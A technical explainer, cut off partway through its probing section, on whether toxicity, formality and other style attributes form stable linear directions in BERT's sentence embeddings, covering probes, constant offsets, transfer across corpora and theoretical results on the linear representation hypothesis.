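# Whether toxicity and other style attributes are stable linear directions in BERT

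## What it means for a style to be a direction in BERT's space

BERT is a neural network, released by Google in 2018, that turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Programs can then classify, search or filter text using those vectors instead of the words. Many methods for detecting or softening toxic language assume that the vectors for the rude and civil versions of a message differ by a step in a particular direction, and that this direction is the same whatever the message is about. If so, one can measure toxicity by how far a vector lies along that direction and remove it by subtraction, and perhaps do the same for formality or politeness. The assumption combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

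### From text to vectors

BERT first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special classification token (CLS) in front of them. Each token starts with a vector that is the sum of three learned vectors, for the token itself, its position and the segment of the input it belongs to. In the base model that vector has 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers; the large model has 1,024 numbers and 24 layers. Every layer recomputes each token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens in the text, to the left and to the right. The word "sick" therefore starts with the same token vector in "a sick child" and "a sick guitar solo" but ends with a different vector in each. This is why BERT and its relatives, such as RoBERTa, are called contextual encoders. An insult's effect on the vectors can also depend on everything around it, which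 is why there is doubt about whether toxicity has a fixed direction.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, blanked out most of them, and had the network predict the originals. They also trained it to tell whether one passage really followed another. Neither task used labels for toxicity or any other style, so a toxicity direction in BERT, if there is one, is a by-product of predicting missing words.

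A toxicity label usually belongs to a whole comment, so researchers need one vector per text, a sentence embedding. Write $h_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$, in a text of $n$ tokens. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) gives the two standard recipes, which for the last layer of the base model are

$$s_{\text{CLS}} = h_1^{(12)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(12)}.$$

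"The BERT embedding of a sentence" can refer to different averages of its token vectors. *WhiteningBERT* includes the classification token in the average, while *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) leaves it out. Some people also average over the last few layers instead of using only the last one.

The choice between the CLS vector and the average of the token vectors matters. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the CLS vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) tested this in *Sentence-BERT* by comparing people's ratings of how similar two sentences are in meaning with the cosine between the sentences' embeddings (1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles). Over seven datasets, the rank correlation, scaled so that 100 is perfect, averaged 29.19 for the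 CLS vector and 54.81 for averaged tokens. Averaging GloVe vectors, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context, scored 61.32. Because of such results, *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) uses averaging by default. BERT's embeddings may still contain the information about meaning despite these poor scores, because a cosine counts every coordinate equally, while a classifier that learns its own weights can ignore noisy coordinates.

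Developers can use BERT in two ways. In fine-tuning, they add an output layer and adjust all of BERT's parameters on labelled examples. In frozen use, they leave the parameters unchanged and train only a small model on BERT's vectors. Frozen use was not much worse on the task where Devlin and colleagues compared the two, which was finding names of people and places in news text. The fine-tuned base model scored 96.4, and a separate network fed with the last four frozen layers scored 96.1. With only the second-to-last frozen layer the score was 95.6, and with only the last it was 94.9, so the choice of layer also matters.

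Style directions are most interesting to look for in frozen BERT. A fine-tuned toxicity classifier ends in a linear layer applied to the CLS vector, and training separates toxic from non-toxic texts along the direction that layer uses. Finding a toxicity direction in the fine-tuned model is therefore evidence about the fine-tuning, but it provides little evidence about what BERT had learned from ordinary text.

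### Style, content and the toxicity label

*From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) defines content as what a text conveys and style as how the text conveys it. A style attribute, such as formality, is a property of the latter. The paper's example of a formal sentence is "Please, let us know of your needs", and the informal counterpart is "What do you want?". The second sentence is also shorter and blunter, and it is a direct question rather than an invitation. Subtracting one sentence's embedding from the other's gives a vector that combines all of these differences, with nothing to mark which of them is formality.

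In practice, work on automatic restyling mostly treats style as whatever labels a style-specific corpus comes with, according to the review *Text Style Transfer* (2020). Sentiment therefore counts as a style, although turning a positive restaurant review into a negative one changes what it conveys. An overview with the same main title, *Text Style Transfer* (2024), notes that some tasks also depend on the assumption that each token carries either style or content, never both. Toxic comments fit this assumption poorly. In the comment "but hillary's a liar", an example from *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace in Language Model* (Wang, Sudhakar and Ji, 2021), the word that makes the comment toxic is also the accusation, so blanking it out removes most of the message.

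More recent work has not dissolved the problem. In January 2026 Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues, in *A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style*, put the neglect of style representations down partly to conflicting definitions of style, inside language technology and outside it. Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026), in *STEB*, a benchmark of style embeddings, allow that style and content may not be fully disjoint in the first place. One of their tests has the model match texts by style while a decoy shares the topic and not the style. RoBERTa-base scored 10.27 out of 100 on this, against 77.95 on datasets about single linguistic features, where it was one of the best models. So the encoder captures a good deal about style, but topic swamps it when one compares whole embeddings. (That leaves open whether some direction inside the embedding carries style alone.)

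A classifier trained on style labels can also learn topic instead of style. If the formal texts in a corpus are mostly about law and the informal ones mostly about football, it can get the labels right by recognising the topic. In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) controlled for this using parallel translations of the Bible, in which the same verse exists in several styles. They varied how much content the style classes share, from none to all, and measured the overlap by how much knowing the content reveals about the style label. Most corpora lack this control, so a direction fitted on them may be partly a topic direction.

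Toxicity poses an extra difficulty because its label is a judgement, which datasets record in different ways. Wang and colleagues describe two common sources. In the Wikipedia corpus, a comment is labelled 1 if a majority of annotators found it toxic and 0 otherwise. In Civil Comments, a collection from a commenting platform, the label is the fraction of annotators who found the comment toxic. A comment that four in ten annotators find toxic would get 0 under the Wikipedia scheme and 0.4 under the Civil Comments scheme. Directions fitted on these two corpora could therefore differ because the labels differ, even if BERT's geometry were perfectly regular.

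### Four claims inside one assumption

Write $h(x)$ for the sentence embedding of a text $x$. "Toxicity is a stable linear direction" can then mean any of four things.

*Separability.* There is a vector $w$ and a number $b$ such that

$$w\cdot h(x) + b > 0 \quad\text{exactly when } x \text{ is toxic.}$$

The product $w\cdot h$ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The points where the whole expression equals zero form a hyperplane, a flat boundary perpendicular to $w$. Researchers test this claim with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on frozen embeddings. Nobody expects a perfect split on real data, so researchers judge the claim by the probe's accuracy. They must measure that accuracy on texts the probe did not see in training, because in 768 dimensions a hyperplane can separate up to 769 points in general position under any labelling,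 even a random one.

*Constant offset.* Take pairs of texts, toxic $t_i$ and neutral $n_i$, that otherwise mean the same. Their difference vectors are nearly equal:

$$h(t_i) - h(n_i) \approx v \quad\text{for every pair } i.$$

Any method that detoxifies a text by subtracting a fixed vector needs the difference between a toxic text and its neutral counterpart to be about the same for every pair. This is harder to test than separability because it requires paired texts. For gender, one can create pairs by swapping "he" and "she". Wang and colleagues list three reasons why swapping words fails for toxicity: there are many offensive words, their offensiveness often depends on context, and they have no inoffensive equivalents. Someone has to choose each neutral counterpart, and the difference vector depends on that choice.

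*Transfer.* A direction and threshold fitted on corpus $A$ also work on corpus $B$, with an error rate below some tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{error}_B(w_A, b_A) \le \varepsilon.$$

A weaker version carries over only the direction $w_A$ and sets a new threshold on $B$. The word "stable" refers to this weaker version.

*Use.* Let $g$ be whatever turns the embedding into an output, for example a prediction of missing words or a toxicity score. Moving the embedding along $w$ changes the output as it would change for a more toxic text:

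$$g(h + \alpha w) \text{ is increasingly like the output for toxic text as } \alpha \text{ grows.}$$

The evidence here has to come from the model's output, not from the probe, because adding $w$ always raises the probe's reading along $w$, whether or not the model uses it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) write out the identity in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*: $(h+\alpha w)\cdot w = h\cdot w + \alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$.

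A constant offset does not guarantee separability. If two neutral texts are at (0, 0) and (1, 0) and toxicity adds exactly (1, 0) to each, the toxic version of the first lands on the same point as the neutral version of the second, so no boundary of any shape can tell them apart. Toxic and neutral texts can also be separable without differing by a constant offset.

### Two examples in two dimensions

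Suppose BERT's space had two dimensions instead of 768, and we had one neutral and one toxic text from each of two contexts, A and B, such as two discussion forums.

| Text | Position | Score $x - 0.1$ | Score along the mean difference vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, neutral | (0, 0) | −0.1 | 0 |
| A, toxic | (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B, neutral | (0, 3) | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| B, toxic | (0.2, 4) | 0.1 | 2.12 |

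The vertical line $x = 0.1$ separates all four points, so separability holds across both contexts. The difference vectors are another matter. In A toxicity is a step to the right, (1, 0). In B it is a step almost straight up, (0.2, 1). Their cosine is

$$\frac{1\cdot 0.2 + 0\cdot 1}{1\cdot\sqrt{0.2^2+1^2}} = \frac{0.2}{1.02} \approx 0.20,$$

an angle of nearly 79 degrees. A probe with perfect accuracy is compatible with difference vectors that barely agree.

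Suppose we try to detoxify the toxic text from B by subtracting the step learned in A. This moves the text to (−0.8, 4), where the probe scores it −0.9, well within the neutral range. But the text is now 1.28 away from its real neutral counterpart at (0, 3), up from 1.02 before the subtraction.

Averaging the two difference vectors doesn't help either. Along the mean vector, (0.6, 0.5), the neutral text from B scores higher than the toxic text from A, as the last column of the table shows. The mean's cosine with each difference vector is still 0.77 or 0.78, so an analyst who compared every difference vector only with the mean could easily miss that they point in different directions.

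In this example, the probe's direction transfers from A to B, but its threshold has to change. A probe fitted on A alone would naturally have its boundary midway, at $x = 0.5$, which classifies both texts from B as neutral. The texts are still in the right order along the axis, so moving the threshold to 0.1 fixes the classification. The probe would therefore pass an evaluation based only on ranking but fail one based on accuracy at the old threshold.

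In a worse case, context A stays as it was, but B's neutral text is at (1, 1) and its toxic text is at (0, 1). The line $x = 0.5$ still separates the two texts within each context, but toxicity now points right in A and left in B, and no single line separates all four points. If some $w = (w_1, w_2)$ and $b$ did, the two toxic texts would require $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. The two neutral texts would require $b \le 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$, a contradiction. A probe fitted on A gets every text in B wrong, and changing its threshold cannot fix this because it scores B's neutral text higher than its toxic one. This might happen with a swear word that marks abuse in one forum and friendship in another.

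The most instructive thing about this arrangement is how good it looks on other tests.

 

Principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which a set of vectors varies most, would fit all of the difference vectors with one axis, since (1, 0) and (−1, 0) lie on the same line. Deleting the $x$ coordinate moves each toxic text exactly onto its neutral counterpart. The two contexts therefore share a one-dimensional subspace that can be removed to erase the difference, but they have no common toxicity direction because their difference vectors point opposite ways. In the earlier example, the same deletion leaves B's texts at (0, 3) and (0, 4), which are still easy to tell apart within B.

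### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. In a September 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues trace its current popularity to a 2022 paper in which Elhage and colleagues made this claim. They count 11 new papers using the term in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method and do not test it.

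The survey uses Lewis Smith's 2024 distinction between a strong and a weak form of the claim that features are linear directions. The strong form is that all the features a network uses are linear directions. One clear counterexample refutes this, and there are several. For instance, some text-generating models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is that only some features are linear directions. This is much harder to refute than it sounds, because a defender can reply that any feature shown to be nonlinear was never one of the "some". Confirmations don't accumulate either, because a linear direction for gender in one model is no evidence about toxicity in another. The weak form is therefore close to useless for someone building a toxicity filter, who needs to know whether toxicity in particular is a linear direction.

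Lee and colleagues propose to replace the slogan with a statement about one case at a time. Fix a model $M$, a location $l$ in it (such as a layer), a feature $f$ and an evaluation dataset $D$. The feature is linearly represented there if

$$\exists\, W, b:\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\ell_f\big(W\,\text{emb}(x) + b,\; y_f(x)\big)\right] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\text{emb}(x)$ is the embedding at that location, $y_f(x)$ is the correct label, $\ell_f$ is a penalty for wrong answers and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the left side is just one minus the accuracy of a linear probe. This is the separability claim with its conditions filled in, and it can be false.

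Evidence for a linear direction can depend on both the feature and the dataset. In a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, linear probes for black versus white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99%. Vector arithmetic on GloVe word vectors solved 75% of word analogies on one test and fewer than 30% on a larger one.

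The inequality covers what Lee and colleagues call formation, which is whether a feature becomes linearly readable in the embedding. They distinguish formation from use, which requires that a specified change to the embedding produce the corresponding change in the model's output. A probe can establish formation but not use, because a vector can contain information that nothing downstream depends on.

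The definition does not guarantee stability across contexts, because it fixes a dataset first and only requires that $W$ and $b$ exist for that dataset. Toxicity can therefore be linearly represented on both forum A and forum B with opposite directions, as in the example where the two steps pointed right and left. To claim that a direction is stable, one has to name at least two datasets and require the same $w$ to work on both.

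A testable version of the claim for BERT might be that a linear probe, fitted on the frozen base model's averaged last-layer embeddings of Wikipedia comments labelled by majority vote, has an error of at most 10% on new Wikipedia comments and under 10% on Civil Comments. Evidence for such a claim has to come from encoders. The survey's table of supporting and contrary findings contains no BERT-type model, and its one entry on detoxification concerns models that generate text.

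## Theory: what masked-word training implies about directions

BERT learned by predicting missing words, so if it has a toxicity direction, that direction either helps with prediction or is a by-product of something that does. There is some reason to expect directions, because the last step of prediction is linear. This means that for any two words, there is a fixed direction along which one becomes more likely relative to the other. However, that direction lies in a space that most studies of BERT don't examine, and it contrasts only two words, whereas toxicity involves many.

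### Two candidate words

Suppose BERT has to fill the blank in "You are such a ___", and let $h$ be its last-layer vector at the blank. Short descriptions of BERT, such as the one in *Improving Sequence Tagging for Vietnamese Text Using Transformer-based Neural Models* (2020), have this vector go straight into a softmax, which turns a score for each vocabulary word into a probability. The code has an extra step. In the TensorFlow version on Code Climate, a site for reviewing software, a prediction head first passes $h$ through a dense layer with an activation function and then through layer normalisation. The forum post *Understanding BertLMPredictionHead* quotes a version from the software company Hugging Face that also transforms $h$ first, and the port of BERT in the LiBai library uses GELU as the activation function. Writing $t$ for the whole transformation,

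$$t(h) = \text{LayerNorm}\big(\text{GELU}(Wh + d)\big).$$

GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales the coordinates to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned adjustment to each.

The head gives word $w$ the score $t(h)\cdot u_w + \beta_w$, where $u_w$ is the word's output vector and $\beta_w$ is a learned constant. The output vectors are the same ones that represent the words at BERT's input, as *Language models and Automated Essay Scoring* (2019) explains. The softmax then gives

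$$P(w\mid h) = \frac{\exp\big(t(h)\cdot u_w + \beta_w\big)}{\sum_{w'} \exp\big(t(h)\cdot u_{w'} + \beta_{w'}\big)}.$$

If we divide the probability of word $a$ by that of word $b$, the denominators cancel. Taking logarithms,

$$\log\frac{P(a\mid h)}{P(b\mid h)} = t(h)\cdot(u_a - u_b) + (\beta_a - \beta_b).$$

With "moron" as $a$ and "friend" as $b$, this means BERT compares the two words using the same vector $u_a - u_b$ in every context. This is exact, but it holds for any weights, including the random weights BERT has before training, so it can't be evidence that BERT has learned anything about insults. Training only changes the direction of $u_a - u_b$.

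The preference is also linear in $t(h)$, not in $h$, the vector most studies use. By the chain rule, the direction in $h$ that raises the log-odds fastest is $J(h)^\top(u_a-u_b)$, where $J(h)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $t$ at $h$, and this matrix changes with $h$. For example, suppose there are two dimensions, $W$ is the identity, $d$ is zero, there is no layer normalisation, and $u_a - u_b = (1,1)$. At $h = (3,-3)$ the steepest direction is about $(1.01, -0.01)$, because GELU is nearly flat at $-3$. At $h = (-3,3)$ it is about $(-0.01, 1.01)$, which is almost perpendicular to the first direction, although the words are the same.

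This toy case is extreme. In the real model, $t$ might be close to linear over the region that ordinary text occupies, in which case $h$ would work nearly as well as $t(h)$. One could check by fitting the same probe to both. But people who use BERT for embeddings normally discard the head, which computes $t(h)$, the only representation for which the algebra guarantees a linear contrast.

### From two words to a set of words

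A comment can be toxic because of any of a large number of words. Let $T$ be a set of toxic words and $N$ a set of neutral ones. The log-odds that the blank contains some word from $T$ rather than some word from $N$ are

$$L = \log\sum_{a\in T} e^{\,t\cdot u_a + \beta_a} \;-\; \log\sum_{b\in N} e^{\,t\cdot u_b + \beta_b},$$

where $t$ is short for $t(h)$. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials isn't linear. Its gradient, the direction of steepest increase, is an average of word vectors weighted by their probabilities:

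$$\nabla_t L = \sum_{a\in T} P(a\mid T,h)\,u_a \;-\; \sum_{b\in N} P(b\mid N,h)\,u_b.$$

Here $P(a\mid T,h)$ is the probability of $a$ given that the word is one of the toxic ones. These weights depend on the context, so the direction does too. For example, most of the weight might be on "liar" in an argument about politics and on "noob" in a gaming chat.

Suppose there is one neutral word and there are two toxic words, whose vectors relative to the neutral word are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. In a context where the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the direction is $(0.9, 0.1)$. If another context reverses the weights, it is $(0.1, 0.9)$. The cosine between them is

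$$\frac{0.9\cdot 0.1 + 0.1\cdot 0.9}{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} = \frac{0.18}{0.82} \approx 0.22,$$

which is an angle of about 77 degrees. Nothing about the words or the model has changed between the two contexts, only which insult is more likely.

Real insults probably have more in common than these two. If both toxic words share a third coordinate of 2, their vectors become $(1,0,2)$ and $(0,1,2)$, and the cosine between the two contexts' directions rises to $4.18/4.82 \approx 0.87$. So how stable the direction is depends on the size of the shared part of the toxic words' vectors relative to the parts that differ. The masked-word objective doesn't fix that ratio, so one has to measure it.

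A fixed vector can raise toxicity even when the gradient's direction varies with context. In the two-dimensional example with all the constants $\beta$ at zero and the neutral word at the origin, $L = \log(e^{t_1} + e^{t_2})$, so adding $s\cdot(1,1)$ to $t$ raises $L$ by exactly $s$ in every context. But the same vector measures toxicity poorly, so a vector that works for steering does not necessarily work for auditing. The log-odds of a toxic word are 2.0 at $t = (2,-5)$ and $-0.31$ at $t = (-1,-1)$, but the dot products with $(1,1)$ are $-3$ and $-2$, so the context in which a toxic word is much more likely gets the lower score.

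As with probes, such a steering vector can exist even when a few hundred words are split into two lists at random, because BERT's representations have 768 dimensions. Its existence therefore doesn't suggest that BERT has a concept of toxicity.

### What Park and colleagues prove

The best-known theoretical argument for linear directions starts from the same kind of softmax. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, study models that predict the next word using

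$$P(y\mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)\big),$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the vector of the preceding text and $\gamma(y)$ that of a candidate word. They define a concept through pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". The concept has a direction $\bar\gamma$ among the word vectors if the difference within every pair is a positive multiple of $\bar\gamma$. Given this, they prove that the log-odds within a pair are $\alpha\,\lambda(x)\cdot\bar\gamma$, with a positive $\alpha$ that depends on the pair. In other words, one linear probe works for all the pairs.

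The proof repeats the two-word calculation. It becomes a result about a concept because the theorem assumes that the pairs' differences are parallel, which is the point in dispute for toxicity. Suitable pairs are also hard to find, because insults lack neutral equivalents and an insult that BERT splits into several tokens can't fill a single blank.

Park and colleagues also prove a theorem about steering. It uses a direction $\bar\lambda$ among the context vectors that changes the target concept and leaves unchanged every other concept that can vary independently of it. Adding $\bar\lambda$ to $\lambda(x)$ raises the odds of the target value and keeps the odds for the other concepts constant. Toxicity might not satisfy this independence condition. If a word is toxic because of the accusation it expresses, one can't change the toxicity and keep the accusation.

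"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tests the premise on the 7-billion-parameter text-generating model LLaMA-2, using 27 concepts and only words that are single tokens. For each concept, it averages the difference vectors of all word pairs but one and checks whether the remaining pair aligns with the average better than random word pairs do. The remaining pairs aligned better for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. Most of the concepts were grammatical or factual, like verb endings and capital cities. The closest to a style attribute was the contrast between common and rare synonyms, such as "bad" and "terrible". That result is weak evidence that formality is a linear direction, but it has little bearing on toxicity.

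Park and colleagues also point out that training doesn't determine angles. Replacing every word vector $\gamma$ by $A\gamma$ and every context vector $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}\lambda$, for an invertible matrix $A$, leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. If $A$ maps $(1,0)$ to itself and $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$, the two directions above become $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, 0.9)$, and their cosine rises from 0.22 to 0.81 without any change in the predictions. BERT has less of this freedom, because its output vectors double as input vectors and its head ends in a layer normalisation, but its loss doesn't refer to angles either.

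Any such change of coordinates preserves whether two vectors are parallel. The claim that all difference vectors share one direction therefore doesn't depend on the coordinates, but a claim such as "the cosine is 0.8" does. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) generalises this point by distinguishing versions of the hypothesis according to which representations they treat as the same.

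Some attributes have no natural opposite, and toxicity may be one of them, since toxic words contrast only with all other words. Park et al. (2025) extended the theory to such attributes, such as whether the output is about an animal, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They tested it on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, but again only in models that generate text.

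### Why differences might become parallel

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) try to explain the parallel differences that Park and colleagues assume. In their model, each word corresponds to a list of yes-or-no concepts, and different lists correspond to different words. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open, so the next word may be "king" or "queen".

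Jiang and colleagues' first argument assumes that, in every context that doesn't determine a concept's value, the model assigns the same log-odds to its two values, whatever the other concepts are. In a softmax model, these log-odds are the inner product of the context vector with the difference between two word vectors. If the inner products are the same for every pair of words, the differences must be equal, at least within the subspace that these contexts span. The assumption holds when all the concepts are statistically independent. For toxicity, it would mean that a toxic word is as likely, relative to its neutral counterpart, in a recipe as in a quarrel, as long as neither context determines whether the word is toxic, which is clearly false. When concepts depend on each other, Jiang and colleagues show only that the differences lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

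Jiang and colleagues call the equal-odds assumption stringent, and their main argument doesn't use it. The argument relies on contexts that rule out certain words. If a context makes "king" impossible, training has to push the probability of "king" towards zero, which requires an ever larger gap between two scores. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step, then drifts towards the boundary with the widest margin. There is only one such boundary, so the differences for king/queen and man/woman end up pointing the same way. Jiang and colleagues prove this for a simplified part of the training problem, in which each context settles one concept and leaves the rest open. The first version of the proof keeps the context vectors fixed, and the second trains both sets of vectors, starting from mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length.

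I doubt that this mechanism is as strong for toxicity as for grammar or gender, because few contexts make an insult impossible.

Encyclopedia prose comes close, and most of BERT's training text was Wikipedia. But a direction that arose this way might separate encyclopedic writing from all other writing, and toxicity would be only part of that difference.

Jiang and colleagues also give a three-concept example in which a direction depends on context. If training covers only contexts that settle the first two concepts, the step for the second concept depends on the first but not the third. If the first concept is topic and the second is toxicity, the toxicity step differs from topic to topic. Training on a wider range of contexts separates toxicity from topic, although the simulations suggest that it needn't cover every possible context.

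Those simulations are closer to BERT than the paper's title suggests, because the authors trained a model to predict a full list of concepts after hiding random entries. With three to seven concepts, the average cosine between difference vectors for the same concept was at least 0.97, for both words and contexts. However, each context had its own freely adjustable vector, whereas BERT has to compute its vectors from text. In LLaMA-2, the authors compared the average difference between translated sentences with that between translated words. These difference vectors aligned better for matching languages than for unrelated concepts, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. The authors suggest that abstract concepts may need more than one dimension.

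### The last layer and the middle layers

Both sets of theorems concern the vector that enters the softmax. Lee and colleagues stress that the results therefore cover only a model's last layer, and Park and colleagues say that they don't address intermediate layers. In BERT the vector that enters the softmax is $t(h)$, so the theorems don't cover even the output of layer 12. The measurement theorem also holds for $t(h)$ at a blank, because its proof needs only the softmax, and the constants $\beta$ add a fixed amount for each pair.

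Experiments on text-generating models tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. In the studies that Lee and colleagues review, probes and steering for sentiment and detoxification work best there and get worse towards the last layer. For a group of features including persuasion and truthfulness, the best layer was the 15th of 28. The nonlinear representations in the review come most often from the last layer.

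Lee and colleagues cite work by Skean and colleagues on why middle layers often give better embeddings overall, but they leave open why those embeddings are more linear. One possibility is that the last layer has to organise its vectors around the choice of the next word, so an attribute of the whole text matters there only to the extent that it affects that choice. Whatever the explanation, a clear toxicity direction in a middle layer wouldn't confirm the softmax theorems, nor would its absence refute them.

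Frequency in the training data may also matter. Merullo and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, found that relations between two things tend to be linear when the things often occur together, such as countries and their capitals. Relations between rarer combinations, such as companies and their chief executives, were not linear. If the same applies to style, common contrasts might have cleaner directions than rare ones, but these results concern facts in text generators rather than style in BERT.

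### From a blank to a sentence embedding

Even a perfect direction at a masked position wouldn't show that sentence embeddings have one, because the masked-word objective doesn't train those embeddings directly. It scores predictions only at the 15% of tokens chosen for prediction. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, a mask token replaces 80% of these, a random token replaces 10%, and the other 10% stay unchanged. BERT therefore predicts a word that is visible at its own position for only about 1.5% of all tokens, whereas every word is visible when someone embeds a finished comment.

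The average of the token vectors never enters the loss. If one token's vector moves by $\delta$ in a text of $n$ tokens and the others don't change, the average moves by $\delta/n$, but in practice the others move too. The CLS vector is trained directly, to judge whether one passage follows another. Style could help the model judge this, since a legal clause rarely follows football chat, but the task is to compare two passages, which doesn't require a common scale of formality or rudeness.

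Some evidence suggests that sentence embeddings can have regular offsets anyway. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They made the same change of subject in different sentences and measured how the embeddings shifted in ModernBERT, a newer encoder. The offsets had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, which is close to a constant offset, but this result covers only one kind of word swap in one rigid template.

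They explain this by treating a sentence's vector as a sum of words bound to grammatical roles:

$$h = W\,\text{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i\, r_i^\top\Big) + b,$$

where $f_i$ is the vector of a word, $r_i$ is the vector of its role, and vec lays out a matrix as one long vector. Changing the subject from $f$ to $f'$ shifts $h$ by $W\,\text{vec}\big((f'-f)\,r_{\text{subject}}^\top\big)$. The rest of the sentence cancels out, but the role doesn't. If this account holds for insults, replacing "actor" with "idiot" produces one offset when the idiot is the subject and another when he is the object. If the two role vectors are perpendicular, so are the two offsets before $W$ acts on them. A single toxicity direction would then require $W$ to bring the roles together, or the insults to share something outside this structure.

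### Features that are not directions

Some features have a regular geometry without being directions. For example, Lee and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues found the weekdays arranged in a circle in the text generators GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. If the days are evenly spaced, the step from one day to the next turns by about 51 degrees each time, so no fixed vector represents "one day later". A line can still separate any one day from the other six, so a linear probe for "Monday" could be perfect.

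Linear probes fail more completely on the representation that Csordás and colleagues found in gated recurrent units, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. These networks encode a token's position in the magnitude of a vector, so different positions form concentric shells. A flat boundary cannot separate an inner shell from one that surrounds it, and moving between shells requires scaling the vector rather than adding to it. BERT's prediction head would be poorly suited to a code like this, since layer normalisation removes most differences in magnitude.

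Neither example involves style or a BERT-type encoder. Rudeness is not cyclic like the days of the week, and a model does not have to store it as a position in a sequence. The examples show only that a feature represented by a neural network is not necessarily linear.

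## Probing experiments: reading style from frozen encoders

Masked-word training can produce a toxicity direction but doesn't guarantee one, so researchers have to test for it, usually with a linear probe. On BERT, linear probes do about as well as small neural-network probes, which suggests that the information they detect can be read linearly. However, most of the recent evidence concerns identity groups and grammar rather than toxicity, and both kinds of probe do badly on several hate-speech datasets.

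### How a probe finds its direction

A linear probe is usually a logistic regression on the embeddings $h(x)$. With two classes, it estimates the probability that a text is toxic as

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(w\cdot h(x)+b)\big)}.$$

Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \Big[y_i\log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-p(x_i)\big)\Big] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a toxic text and 0 for a neutral one. The sum penalises confident mistakes, and the last term keeps the weights small. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

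$$w = \frac{1}{2\lambda}\sum_i \big(y_i - p(x_i)\big)\,h(x_i).$$

The probe's direction is therefore a weighted sum of the training embeddings. Toxic texts have positive weights and neutral texts have negative ones, and the texts that the probe gets most wrong count most. The formula does not separate toxicity from anything else the toxic training texts share, such as their topic.

The direction that best classifies an attribute can also differ from the direction in which the attribute shifts a text. Suppose toxic texts lie on average $(1,1)$ away from neutral ones, and the second coordinate has ten times the standard deviation of the first within each group. If both groups are normally distributed with the same variances and uncorrelated coordinates, the best linear classifier divides each coordinate of the difference by its variance. The resulting direction is proportional to $(1, 0.01)$,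 about 44 degrees away from $(1,1)$. The probe gives the second coordinate little weight because it is noisy, even though toxicity shifts texts equally along both coordinates. Subtracting the direction found by an accurate probe may therefore be a poor way to remove the attribute.

An accuracy of 90% on new texts means that at least one direction predicts the label with 10% error in that corpus. How good that is depends on how common each label is. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) uses a five-class version of the same probe to classify BERT's vectors for words in fiction as time, space, causality, character or other. Of its 5,088 words, 3,570 are "other", so always predicting "other" would be 70% accurate. Only 25 are about causality, so a 30% test set contains seven or eight of them, and a single word changes the score for that class by more than 12 percentage points.

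### How many labellings a hyperplane can fit

A probe can succeed on its training texts without the embeddings containing anything relevant. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how easily this happens. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions, in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on), and label each one by flipping a coin. The probability that a hyperplane separates the two classes, in the form given by *Linear separability* (2015), is

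$$F(N,d) = \frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{i}\qquad\text{for } N\ge d+1,$$

and it is 1 for any smaller number of points. In the plane, three points are always separable. With four points the formula gives $(1+3+3)/8 = 7/8$, so 14 of the 16 labellings work. One of the two that fail is the earlier example of two forums in which toxicity points in opposite directions.

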